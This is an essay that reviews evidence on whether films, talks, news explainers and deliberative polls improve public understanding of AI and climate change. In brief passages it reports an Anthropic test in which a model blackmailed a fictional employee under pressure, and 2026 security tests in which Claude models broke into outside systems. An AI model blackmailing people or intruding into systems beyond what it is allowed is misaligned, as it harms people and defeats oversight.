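Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change at Yale University, surveyed Americans a week before the release of the film *The Day After Tomorrow* and again after it had played for three weekends. In the second survey, he included extra people who had seen the film so that he could compare them with people who had not, according to the abstract of *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). His later essay, *The Day After Tomorrow*, reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. More than 80% of viewers expected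 more intense weather over the next 50 years, also compared with 72% of non-viewers.

Viewers may have been more worried about the climate because people who already worried about it were more likely to buy a ticket. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, and viewers were still more worried than non-viewers. This solves only part of the problem, because people of the same age and party can differ in how much they already cared about the climate.

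The survey from before the release doesn't help much in judging whether the film caused the 11-point gap. About 10% of Americans saw the film, so even if it caused the whole gap, concern nationwide would have risen by only about 1 point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. A stronger design would survey the same people before and after the release, including some who didn't see the film. Leiserowitz also describes a third survey, four months after the release, meant to detect lasting effects, but he doesn't say in his essay whether it found any.

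He writes that the film changed viewers' "conceptual model" of climate change. He considers it especially telling that they were more likely to believe global warming could stop the Gulf Stream or cause a new ice age, which are both premises of the plot. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera... action?*, calls the film scientifically inaccurate, so a viewer who adopted its account of the climate could have become more concerned but less well informed.

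British viewers reacted differently. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, had 300 filmgoers in Norwich fill in a questionnaire just before and just after watching. Their concern about climate change rose, but they thought extreme events were less likely to result from it. Because the same people answered both times, these changes can't come from differences between those who saw the film and those who didn't. Lowe and colleagues report that viewers had trouble telling the science from the fiction. Perhaps the tidal wave in Manhattan made real warnings seem like part of the film. The British and American studies used different questions and waited different lengths of time, so they don't contradict each other outright, but the British result is a good reason to doubt that the film caused the whole American gap in expected weather.

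The film also led people to look for information. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart examined traffic to six websites on global warming and found that it was higher from 10 days before the release until 19 days after. Because the rise began before the release, publicity must have caused the first part of it. Two organisations launched their pages about the film only on release day and missed the first week of extra visitors. The makers of an AI documentary could publish a page explaining how AI works before the release, since even a film that doesn't explain this can bring people to the page.

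### Few documentaries have faced a proper test

Audiences may take more from a documentary than from a disaster film because it is presented as fact. In *An inconvenient source?*, Yeo, Binder and colleagues describe research on the effects of science documentaries as scant. In their own experiment, they showed viewers an altered clip from *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film about global warming. Viewers were more inclined to act, for example by discussing the information, when it came from an authoritative speaker than when it came from an anonymous one. However, the researchers measured viewers' intentions, not their knowledge.

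Viewers' intentions right after a documentary can be a very poor guide to their later behavior. *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* reports three randomized experiments on one film. In the second, the film raised the share of people who intended to eat less meat from 20% to 68% when researchers asked immediately. In the first, which better guarded against people giving the answers they thought researchers wanted, the film had no detectable effect on how much meat people reported eating 12 days later.

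Effects on behaviour can also fade. Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, describes a study in which purchases of carbon offsets rose by 50% in areas where *An Inconvenient Truth* was shown, but a year later there was little difference.

The best-known recent documentary about technology is *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix film about how social media companies hold people's attention. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group whose members appear in the film, reported in *Awareness in Action* that it had reached more than 100 million viewers by 2025. There seems to be no published controlled study of what viewers learned from it.

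Such a study would be worth running because the film represents an algorithm as three men, all played by the same actor, who discuss what to show a user next. Santa Clara University's *The Social Dilemma is a half missed opportunity* objects to this portrayal because experts in the same film explain that algorithms choose very differently from humans and can do harm without ill intent. Viewers therefore get a correct statement and a vivid scene that conflicts with it. Chen's companion video led people to attribute mental capacities to language models that the narrator had never mentioned, so the scene could plausibly influence viewers more than the statement. Researchers could test this by showing one group the film with those scenes and another group the film without them.

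### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas in March 2026. It combines one person's story with a broad overview of AI. Roher, who is about to become a father and is frightened of what AI may do, looks for people who can tell him what sort of world his child will live in. The people he interviews for the overview include researchers who expect catastrophe, enthusiasts, critics of AI's present harms, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

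As with the Air Canada story, viewers can follow the plot without learning how AI works. Here the plot is about a man's anxiety, not anything an AI system did. The film spends a long time explaining AI but never goes very deep, according to Nonfics' review *The AI Doc*. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* suggests that Roher made it for people who occasionally use a chatbot and don't know why the technology is controversial. They might still learn something from a shallow explanation.

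Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology who appears in the film, hoped it would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for the climate. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) presents the film as a chance to speed up public understanding. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Harris argued that the race between AI companies will change once people are more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to a rival. On that view, the film is meant to work partly through shared fear. Roher said in the same interview that he was "really scared" and struggled to put what he had learned out of his mind.

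Critics accuse the film of false balance, but for different reasons. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that it gives people who predict extinction far more authority than their evidence deserves. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Roher interviewed, thinks it exaggerates both AI's dangers and its promise. *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) describes how Roher talks first to the pessimists and then, when his wife asks him to find hope, to the enthusiasts. Both groups assume that AI is enormously powerful, which Bender disputes.

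The charge is hard to settle because it depends on how expert opinion is divided. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports figures from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A film would misrepresent those researchers if it presented extinction as nearly certain or treated the risk as baseless. However, a director can't determine from the survey how much screen time each view should get.

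Weiss-Blatt's objections to particular statements are easier to assess. In one scene Roher asks whether anyone taught an AI model to blackmail a fictional employee, and an interviewee replies that it learned to do so on its own. Weiss-Blatt points out that researchers at Anthropic tried hundreds of prompts and put the model under strong pressure before it behaved this way. The reply could be true, since pressuring a model isn't the same as training it to blackmail people. But viewers who don't hear about the set-up may think a chatbot did this unprompted in ordinary use.

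Weiss-Blatt's case on water is weaker. Another interviewee says that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt answers that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used 905 million gallons in a year while the county's golf courses used 29 billion. The comparison puts the data centres' use in proportion, but county totals can't show whether one town's supply is under strain.

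No audience survey seems to show which of these impressions viewers took home. The available figures cover reach. The film earned $1,271,825 in American cinemas, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*, or about 106,000 people at $12 a ticket. The Center for Humane Technology wrote in September that hundreds of millions can now watch it, but that is the number with access to a streaming service that carries it. The group also offers a discussion guide and ways to join a campaign, which might leave viewers feeling less helpless, though nobody has measured that either.

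Researchers could run a useful test of the film without deciding who is right about extinction. They could pay a random half of a sample to watch it and, a week later, ask everyone two questions to which the correct answer is no: whether the blackmail happened to a real person, and whether a chatbot's model learns from each conversation.

### One evening at Harvard

Public events have produced slightly better data. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him for about 35 minutes. One of Kestin's objections was that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another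 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match before-and-after survey answers for 89 of them. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate (midpoint of the range) | 50% | 70% |
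| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the risk at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| "Very" or "completely" confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The median makes the change look bigger than it was. It can only move by whole ranges, and it rose from the 40–60% range to the next one up, while the mean rose by about 6 points. Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher range the second time and 6 chose a lower one.

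Those who knew least about the subject changed most:

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The pattern among the others is clearer, but Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who were impressed by the talk might have remembered knowing less than they did.

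The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. Some of the gap exists because the researchers' question didn't include the condition that companies proceed unimpeded. Even so, the results can't show how the general public would react to the same talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left unconvinced, the average change among the 89 who answered both overstates the talk's effect on the audience.

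Without a control group, it is also unclear how much of the change came from the arguments. People had just heard an author make his case and may have felt that they ought to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Answering the same question twice may also have affected their answers. The organisers could have avoided this by surveying half the audience only before the talk and the other half only after it. They also ran no survey between the talk and the discussion, so there is no way to tell whether Kestin's objections softened the effect. Because people answered at the event, it is not known how long their new estimates lasted.

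Kestin and Soares, one of whom was the speaker, argue that people really updated their beliefs, because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But a one-sided sales pitch can also leave people convinced and confident, so this pattern doesn't distinguish learning from persuasion. The results also can't show whether anyone understood AI better, because no question in the survey had a known right answer.

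They can't show that the event made people fatalistic, either. Respondents had to assume that nobody would intervene, so a person could answer 90% and still believe that a treaty would prevent the disaster. Nearly all of them agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority, which suggests that many thought something could be done.

### Newsrooms that teach about AI

Ten newsrooms have tried to reach people who would never go to such a lecture. In *AI literacy content builds trust and engagement across audiences*, Trusting News, which advises journalists on earning trust, describes making short videos, explainers and illustrated cards about AI for the newsrooms to adapt and share. It then surveyed 275 members of their audiences. In a separate online survey, 2,039 Americans each saw one of three cards, chosen at random.

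In the online survey, 93% of respondents found the material useful, as did 77% of the newsrooms' own audiences. Of the online respondents, 48% said they trusted the news organisation more after seeing one card, and 47% said they were more likely to go back to it for information about AI.

The results were less impressive on one of the project's two main questions, whether people learned anything. In the online group, 59% said most of the information was a review of what they already knew, while 30% said most of it was new. Among the newsrooms' audiences, 70% said they had learned a lot or a little. These are all self-ratings. Some people who called the card a review may have held the misconception it corrected, and some who felt they had learned something may have soon forgotten it.

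Trusting News gave the online group a six-question quiz on recognising AI in everyday products, such as online shops and household devices. It used the scores to sort people by knowledge, not to measure what a card had taught them. People with low scores found the cards useful almost as often as people with high scores (89% against 93%), so usefulness ratings are a poor guide to who needed the lesson.

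Judging the cards by trust could even favour the wrong one. The card on what AI can and can't do, the closest of the three to an explainer, made 38% of its readers more trusting, compared with 49% for the card on spotting AI content and 54% for the one on protecting family and friends from AI dangers. An editor who wanted loyal readers would choose the last card, but nobody knows which of the three gave people the most accurate picture of AI.

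Stated interest also may not predict what people will read. Of the online group, 56% definitely wanted more content like this and another 33% said maybe. Yet browsing records show that only one person in ten searched for anything about AI in March 2025. The online group used AI more than most people do. They also saw the cards in a survey that focused on them, whereas on a phone the cards would compete with everything else in the feed.

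The organisation already had a large sample and random assignment, so it could have measured what people learned from the cards with only small changes to the study. It could have shown no card to a quarter of the 2,039 people and asked everyone the same few questions about new cases. With about 510 people in each group, it would probably have detected a difference of 9 percentage points on any one question.

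## Citizens' panels and deliberative polls on AI

A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue, question experts and discuss it before giving a view. Organisers have hours or days to teach participants about AI, compared with the seconds a newsroom has before a reader scrolls on. Some mini-publics are panels that write recommendations together. Others are deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which each participant answers the same survey before and after the event. Deliberative polls are more useful for studying learning because they can give every participant a score.

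### From the lottery to the final survey

Meta organised a forum on AI glasses and other wearable devices with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab in November 2025. The forum followed the usual steps of a deliberative poll (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

The organisers recruited a representative sample of 319 Americans, along with a control group to answer the surveys without attending. Participants received a briefing as both a document and a video. It was a broad overview that defined terms such as "frontier AI", listed uses and limitations of the technology, and gave arguments for and against each policy proposal. Participants could also question a chatbot that answered only from the briefing, and 56.5% did.

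Small groups then met by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people to speak, intervened when someone was uncivil and moved the group on to the next proposal. Each group drafted questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in front of everyone. Participants can get a mechanistic explanation at this step, but only if somebody thinks to ask for one and an expert explains it well. After several rounds of discussion and expert answers, everyone took the survey again.

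Single-case stories are not a standard part of this procedure, but some organisers build a whole event around them. In the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen workshop*, 26 randomly selected people discussed three invented stories about future public services. The stories were about a digital companion for pregnant women, a personalised AI psychologist, and software that predicts which young people need help.

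Organisers of deliberative polls seek balance by having an advisory committee review the briefing and by putting experts who disagree on the panels. For a second forum that November, on AI agents, *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford CDDRL (the university centre that houses the lab), names the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and academics from two Indian institutions among the reviewers. Some of the reviewers also sat on the expert panels. A reviewer who misses an omission in the briefing may not raise it on the panel either. Opposing experts can also create false balance on a question that most specialists consider settled.

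### Definitions improved more than mechanisms

Participants in the wearables forum answered five multiple-choice questions before and after it.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51% | 79% |
| What AI wearables are | 46% | 60% |
| What it means for a language model to hallucinate | 38% | 55% |
| How AI models learn | 40% | 47% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12% | 13% |

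Participants improved a good deal on the first three questions, which are about what words mean. The last two are about how the systems work. The gain on how models learn was small, and the gain on data could easily be due to chance. A score as low as 12% suggests that one wrong answer was especially tempting, or that people had to tick several right ones. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions but didn't necessarily improve understanding of how AI works.

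This is roughly what one would expect from the briefing, which covered definitions, uses, limitations and policy arguments. Participants gave the subject far more time and attention than news audiences usually do, yet more than half still could not say how an AI model learns. Even several hours of discussion are a poor substitute for an explainer if nobody in the room can describe how models learn.

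Some of the improvement in the table may have come from people seeing the questions twice or looking up the answers. The control group also took both surveys, so its results could have shown how much this mattered. But Stanford's report compares the two groups only before the event, to show that they were similar.

Opinions changed too. The share who wanted no rules on using AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%, and the share who wanted to control for themselves what the glasses record rose from 73% to 86%. Other changes were smaller than they look. Support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public rose from 32% to 39%, but the average rating hardly moved. Meanwhile, the share who answered "don't know" or gave no answer fell from 11% to 3%, so many of the new supporters may have been people who had no opinion before, rather than people the discussion persuaded.

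### Did the forum cause the learning?

The best-controlled deliberative poll on AI took place in Norway in June and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, asked participants about three possible state uses of AI: deciding where refugees should settle, whom to call to a meeting about returning to work after sick leave, and which prisoners to parole.

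*Enhancing public sector AI*, by Arnesen, describes a study that divided 207 people into two groups. One group read about AI and spent five hours discussing it and questioning experts. The other did the same for carbon capture and storage. The second group is a better control than people who stay at home, because both groups gave up a day, talked to strangers and took the survey twice. The averages below come from the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024). Support runs from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), and knowledge from 1 (none) to 5 (very good).

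| | AI group before | AI group after | Carbon group before | Carbon group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated knowledge of AI | 2.39 | 2.78 | 2.15 | 2.16 |
| Support for AI in settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Support for AI in sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Support for AI in parole decisions | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

The carbon group's answers about AI barely changed, so taking the survey twice and enjoying a day of discussion can't explain the change in the AI group. The AI material or the AI discussion raised support by 0.85 to 1.0 points.

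It isn't clear that knowledge raised support. Arnesen and colleagues present the result as experimental evidence for a link between the two, but they did not vary knowledge by itself. The AI group also heard arguments in favour of using AI, met experts and listened to other people's opinions, and any of these could have raised support without improving anyone's understanding. The knowledge scores are also self-ratings, and an easy briefing can make people feel they have learned more than they have.

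To find out which part of an event produces its effects, researchers have to separate the briefing from the discussion. They have not done this for the AI forums described here, but they have for deliberative polls on other subjects. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites a 2010 study by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues, who divided participants in a poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Half discussed sharing tax revenue between towns and then the expansion of the local airport, while the other half discussed them in the opposite order. Halfway through, each group had discussed only one of the two subjects, so the researchers could see what the discussions and expert sessions had added to everything that came before.

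Farrar found that discussion changed opinions on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, much more than opinions on the airport, which was already a familiar dispute. Discussion of AI may likewise change opinions about what a safety test should cover more than opinions about whether AI threatens jobs. But this finding is about opinions, so it doesn't establish that people learn more facts by talking than by reading.

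A more direct test is to give the briefing to people who never join the discussion. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab did this in *California Considers*, a poll on the future of the state with more than 700 participants. Only one of its two control groups received the video briefing. Comparing the two control groups isolates the effect of the video, and comparing the participants with the video group isolates what the rest of the event added. A forum on AI with the same design could show whether a ten-minute film teaches people what "frontier AI" means as well as the whole event does.

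### The other AI panels and their effect on policy

The UK's People's Panel on AI was unusual in using public events to brief its members. Hopkins Van Mil's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) describes a plan for the Sortition Foundation, which runs civic lotteries, to randomly select 12 people. They would attend the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, discuss what they heard with the help of facilitators, and then publish recommendations.

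Conference talks expose a panel to a wide range of speakers, but they are not designed to fit together as a course for beginners. According to the AI Fringe's report on its own events, they expanded the discussion beyond the government summit's focus on the safety of frontier AI. A panel that had attended the summit instead might have come away with different priorities.

That report gave the panel its own chapter, alongside chapters from academia, civil society and industry. In March 2024 the panel's organiser, Connected by Data (2024), wrote that its work was "still having a ripple effect on discussions about policy making". This is the organiser's own judgement, and it refers to discussions rather than changes in law. The panel may have had more influence on how people organise such consultations. Connected by Data now acts as interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign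 to make citizen deliberation central to international AI governance.

Belgium convened a larger panel in early 2024, when 60 randomly chosen residents discussed AI during the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union. Panels like this and the British one end in joint recommendations, which are useful to ministers but can't show what each member understood. Members can agree that AI companies should be more transparent, for example, while having different ideas of what the companies are hiding.

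Companies have paid for some of the largest forums. Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. The November 2025 forum on AI agents involved Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere, and had 503 participants in the United States and India. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to these uses if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action.

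Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* also reports that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred that it ask about their cultural norms rather than guess them from their location or language. Meta calls public consultation an important step, but its summary doesn't name any product the company changed as a result. The Stanford lab has announced a second industry forum for 2026 with more companies.

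Two recent American projects are closer to lawmaking. In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on Colorado's AI law, which covers software that makes decisions about people in areas such as housing and health care, not chatbots. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. That December the lab co-hosted a symposium in Washington on public attitudes to AI. The Hoover Institution, another host, reported that two members of Congress were among the fifty attendees.

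California opened its consultation on AI to every resident in May 2026. People first sent in their experiences and ideas online. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes a planned second stage, in which a smaller group reflecting the state's workforce would discuss the ideas in live forums. California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* explains that a lottery would choose this group from people who had already taken part. This is fair to those who volunteered, but it leaves out anyone who never signed up.

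The state published the results in October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the best-supported themes as holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The governor's office says the recommendations will help guide policy and add to a framework that includes SB 53, the state's transparency law for advanced AI. SB 53 was already law when the consultation began, so it didn't result from the consultation. It is too early to know whether any later law will.

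### Whoever writes the briefing chooses the question

The most serious objection to these events is that the organisers decide what participants discuss. Reviewers can correct a false statement in a briefing, but they are less likely to notice a missing question. In Meta's wearables forum, participants considered what AI glasses should record and who should decide how people use them. Every proposal was premised on people wearing the glasses.

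The choice of stories can have the same effect. One of the three stories at the Norwegian workshop was about predictions, and one of the eight pieces of advice the workshop ended with was to be cautious with predictive analytics. If that story had been about translation software instead, the participants might never have raised the subject.

Company forums may make people better disposed towards AI. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten of the Stanford lab's before-and-after comparisons. These came from three Meta forums, which covered nine countries between 2023 and 2025, with the United States taking part twice. The increases ranged from 1 percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey, and the American share in 2025 rose from 38% to 47%.

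But participants in the Norwegian poll also became more favourable to AI, and that poll was about public authorities' use of AI, not a company's products. Perhaps people generally become more favourable to AI when they learn about particular uses, or perhaps briefings of this type, whoever pays for them, describe the benefits more concretely than the risks. The audience for Nate Soares's talk at Harvard became more worried, so the content of an event matters more than the fact of holding one.

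Organisers usually reply that they submit the briefing to outsiders and let opposing experts speak. This is a real safeguard, and more than most documentaries offer. It would be stronger if the reviewers could add a proposal as well as amend the text, and if participants could vote to discuss something the organisers had left out.

Another reply is to change who organises the event. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) argue for a citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development that would be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They point out that evaluators hired by a company to judge its models against its own risk thresholds can't reassure its rivals. The same reasoning applies to a public forum whose agenda a company has helped to set. Independence would not remove the problem, though, because somebody would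 still have to write the briefing.

### Participants are unusual by the end, and often at the start

Organisers often pay people to attend, and participants spend hours on a subject that most people encounter only in passing. Critics conclude that the results are a poor guide to public opinion. Supporters of deliberative polls agree that participants become atypical, but argue that the method requires it. Ordinary surveys already measure what people think about a subject they have hardly considered, while a deliberative poll is meant to find out what they would think if they had considered it.

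This reply works only if participants were typical to begin with. The Norwegian researchers could check, because they drew 24,001 people from the national population register and had official data on all of them. Fewer than 1% took part. The participants resembled the rest in sex, income and place of birth, but 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn, and 81% had voted in the last national election, compared with 69%. Weighting the results by age, sex and county made almost no difference, but it can't correct for curiosity about AI, which is probably higher among people willing to spend a day discussing it.

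### Can the findings inform people who were not there?

Even a well-run mini-public teaches only its members. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that media coverage could explain the members' reasons to everyone else. Oregon has tried a more direct method, and researchers have tested whether it works, although not on AI.

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 24 voters spent four or five days studying an upcoming ballot measure. They heard from supporters, opponents and neutral experts, then wrote a one-page statement that the state printed in its voters' pamphlet. Other states tried the same model.

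*Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) combined 13 experiments on such statements, with 10,872 registered voters in five states. Some voters, chosen at random, read the statement, while the others read the official voter guide or nothing. All judged whether factual claims about the measure were true and said how sure they were. Scores ran from −2 for a confident wrong answer to +2 for a confident right one.

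The share of confident right answers was higher among voters who had read the statement, by about 10 percentage points for white voters and about 7 points for Hispanic voters. Asian and Black voters also gained slightly less than white voters. The researchers tested whether less faith in public deliberation or different levels of prior knowledge explained these gaps, and found that neither did. Education, age, sex and interest in politics made no detectable difference to how much people learned. An earlier analysis found that Democrats and Republicans learned equally.

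This is good evidence that a page written by ordinary citizens can inform people who never met them. The benefit did not differ by education or political interest, which is especially encouraging for AI, because an explainer that helped only graduates would not help most of the public. Many of the measures also raised technical rather than moral questions, much as a proposal on testing AI models would.

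These results may only partly carry over to AI panels. The researchers showed people the statement, which many would skip at home. They tested claims from the statement and did not ask about new cases. The voters were also reading shortly before an election in which they planned to vote. An AI panel usually publishes its report on a website, and people have no vote to prepare for and no particular reason to read it.

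The experiments tested the page the citizens wrote, so the results may not apply to news coverage of the panel. A news story about one member, such as a retired bus driver who spent a weekend learning about AI, may omit the panel's reasons and could easily leave readers no better informed.

### An illustration: should advanced models need approval before release?

Suppose a mini-public has to decide whether a company must get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced AI model. The event and the numbers below are invented to illustrate what each format could contribute to the briefing.

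The organisers might begin with the story of a single case, such as the 2026 security tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Participants would learn who set up the tests and what went wrong, and would have a specific harm in mind when they discussed the rule. Many would probably conclude that the companies need a regulator's approval.

That conclusion doesn't follow from this story. The break-ins happened during tests, and a rule about releasing models does not cover a company's own testing before release. The story better supports a rule about isolating tests from the internet. Participants also can't learn from it how often such incidents happen or what an approval scheme would cost.

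A broad overview could compare approval with alternatives, such as making companies publish their test results, requiring independent audits, or making companies pay for any harm afterwards. It could report the main objections, including delays, the burden on small firms, and the advantage to companies in countries without such a rule. It could also estimate how well approval would work. For example, if companies submit 100 models over several years and 10 are dangerous, the regulator's tests might catch 8 of those 10 but also fail 9 of the 90 safe models.

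| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator refuses | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Regulator approves | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Participants can now see that more than half of the refusals would be mistakes, and that two dangerous models would reach the public with official approval. People might check the output of those two models less carefully because a regulator had approved them. Experts would disagree about the real figures, so a fair overview would give a range. Participants would still wonder why the tests miss anything. Someone who believes that engineers program each reply might assume that inspectors could find the fault by reading the code.

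An explainer would correct that mistake. Developers don't program a model's replies, and no one can yet tell from its weights everything it will do, so inspectors have to test it in a sample of situations and may miss a fault that appears only in others. The explainer would also distinguish the model from the products that use it. A participant who understood this could ask the experts whether approval would cover the model or each product, and whether a company would have to apply again if it later let an approved model run programs. These questions affect how the law should be written, and neither the story nor the overview would have prompted them.

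The explainer would leave out almost everything else, including costs, foreign competitors and whether the regulator would be competent. A participant who found it easy to follow might feel more qualified to judge the whole policy than they were.

With all three, two participants could agree on every figure in the table and still vote differently. One might think it worth holding back 9 safe models to stop 8 dangerous ones, while the other might object because one of those 9 could help treat their child's illness.
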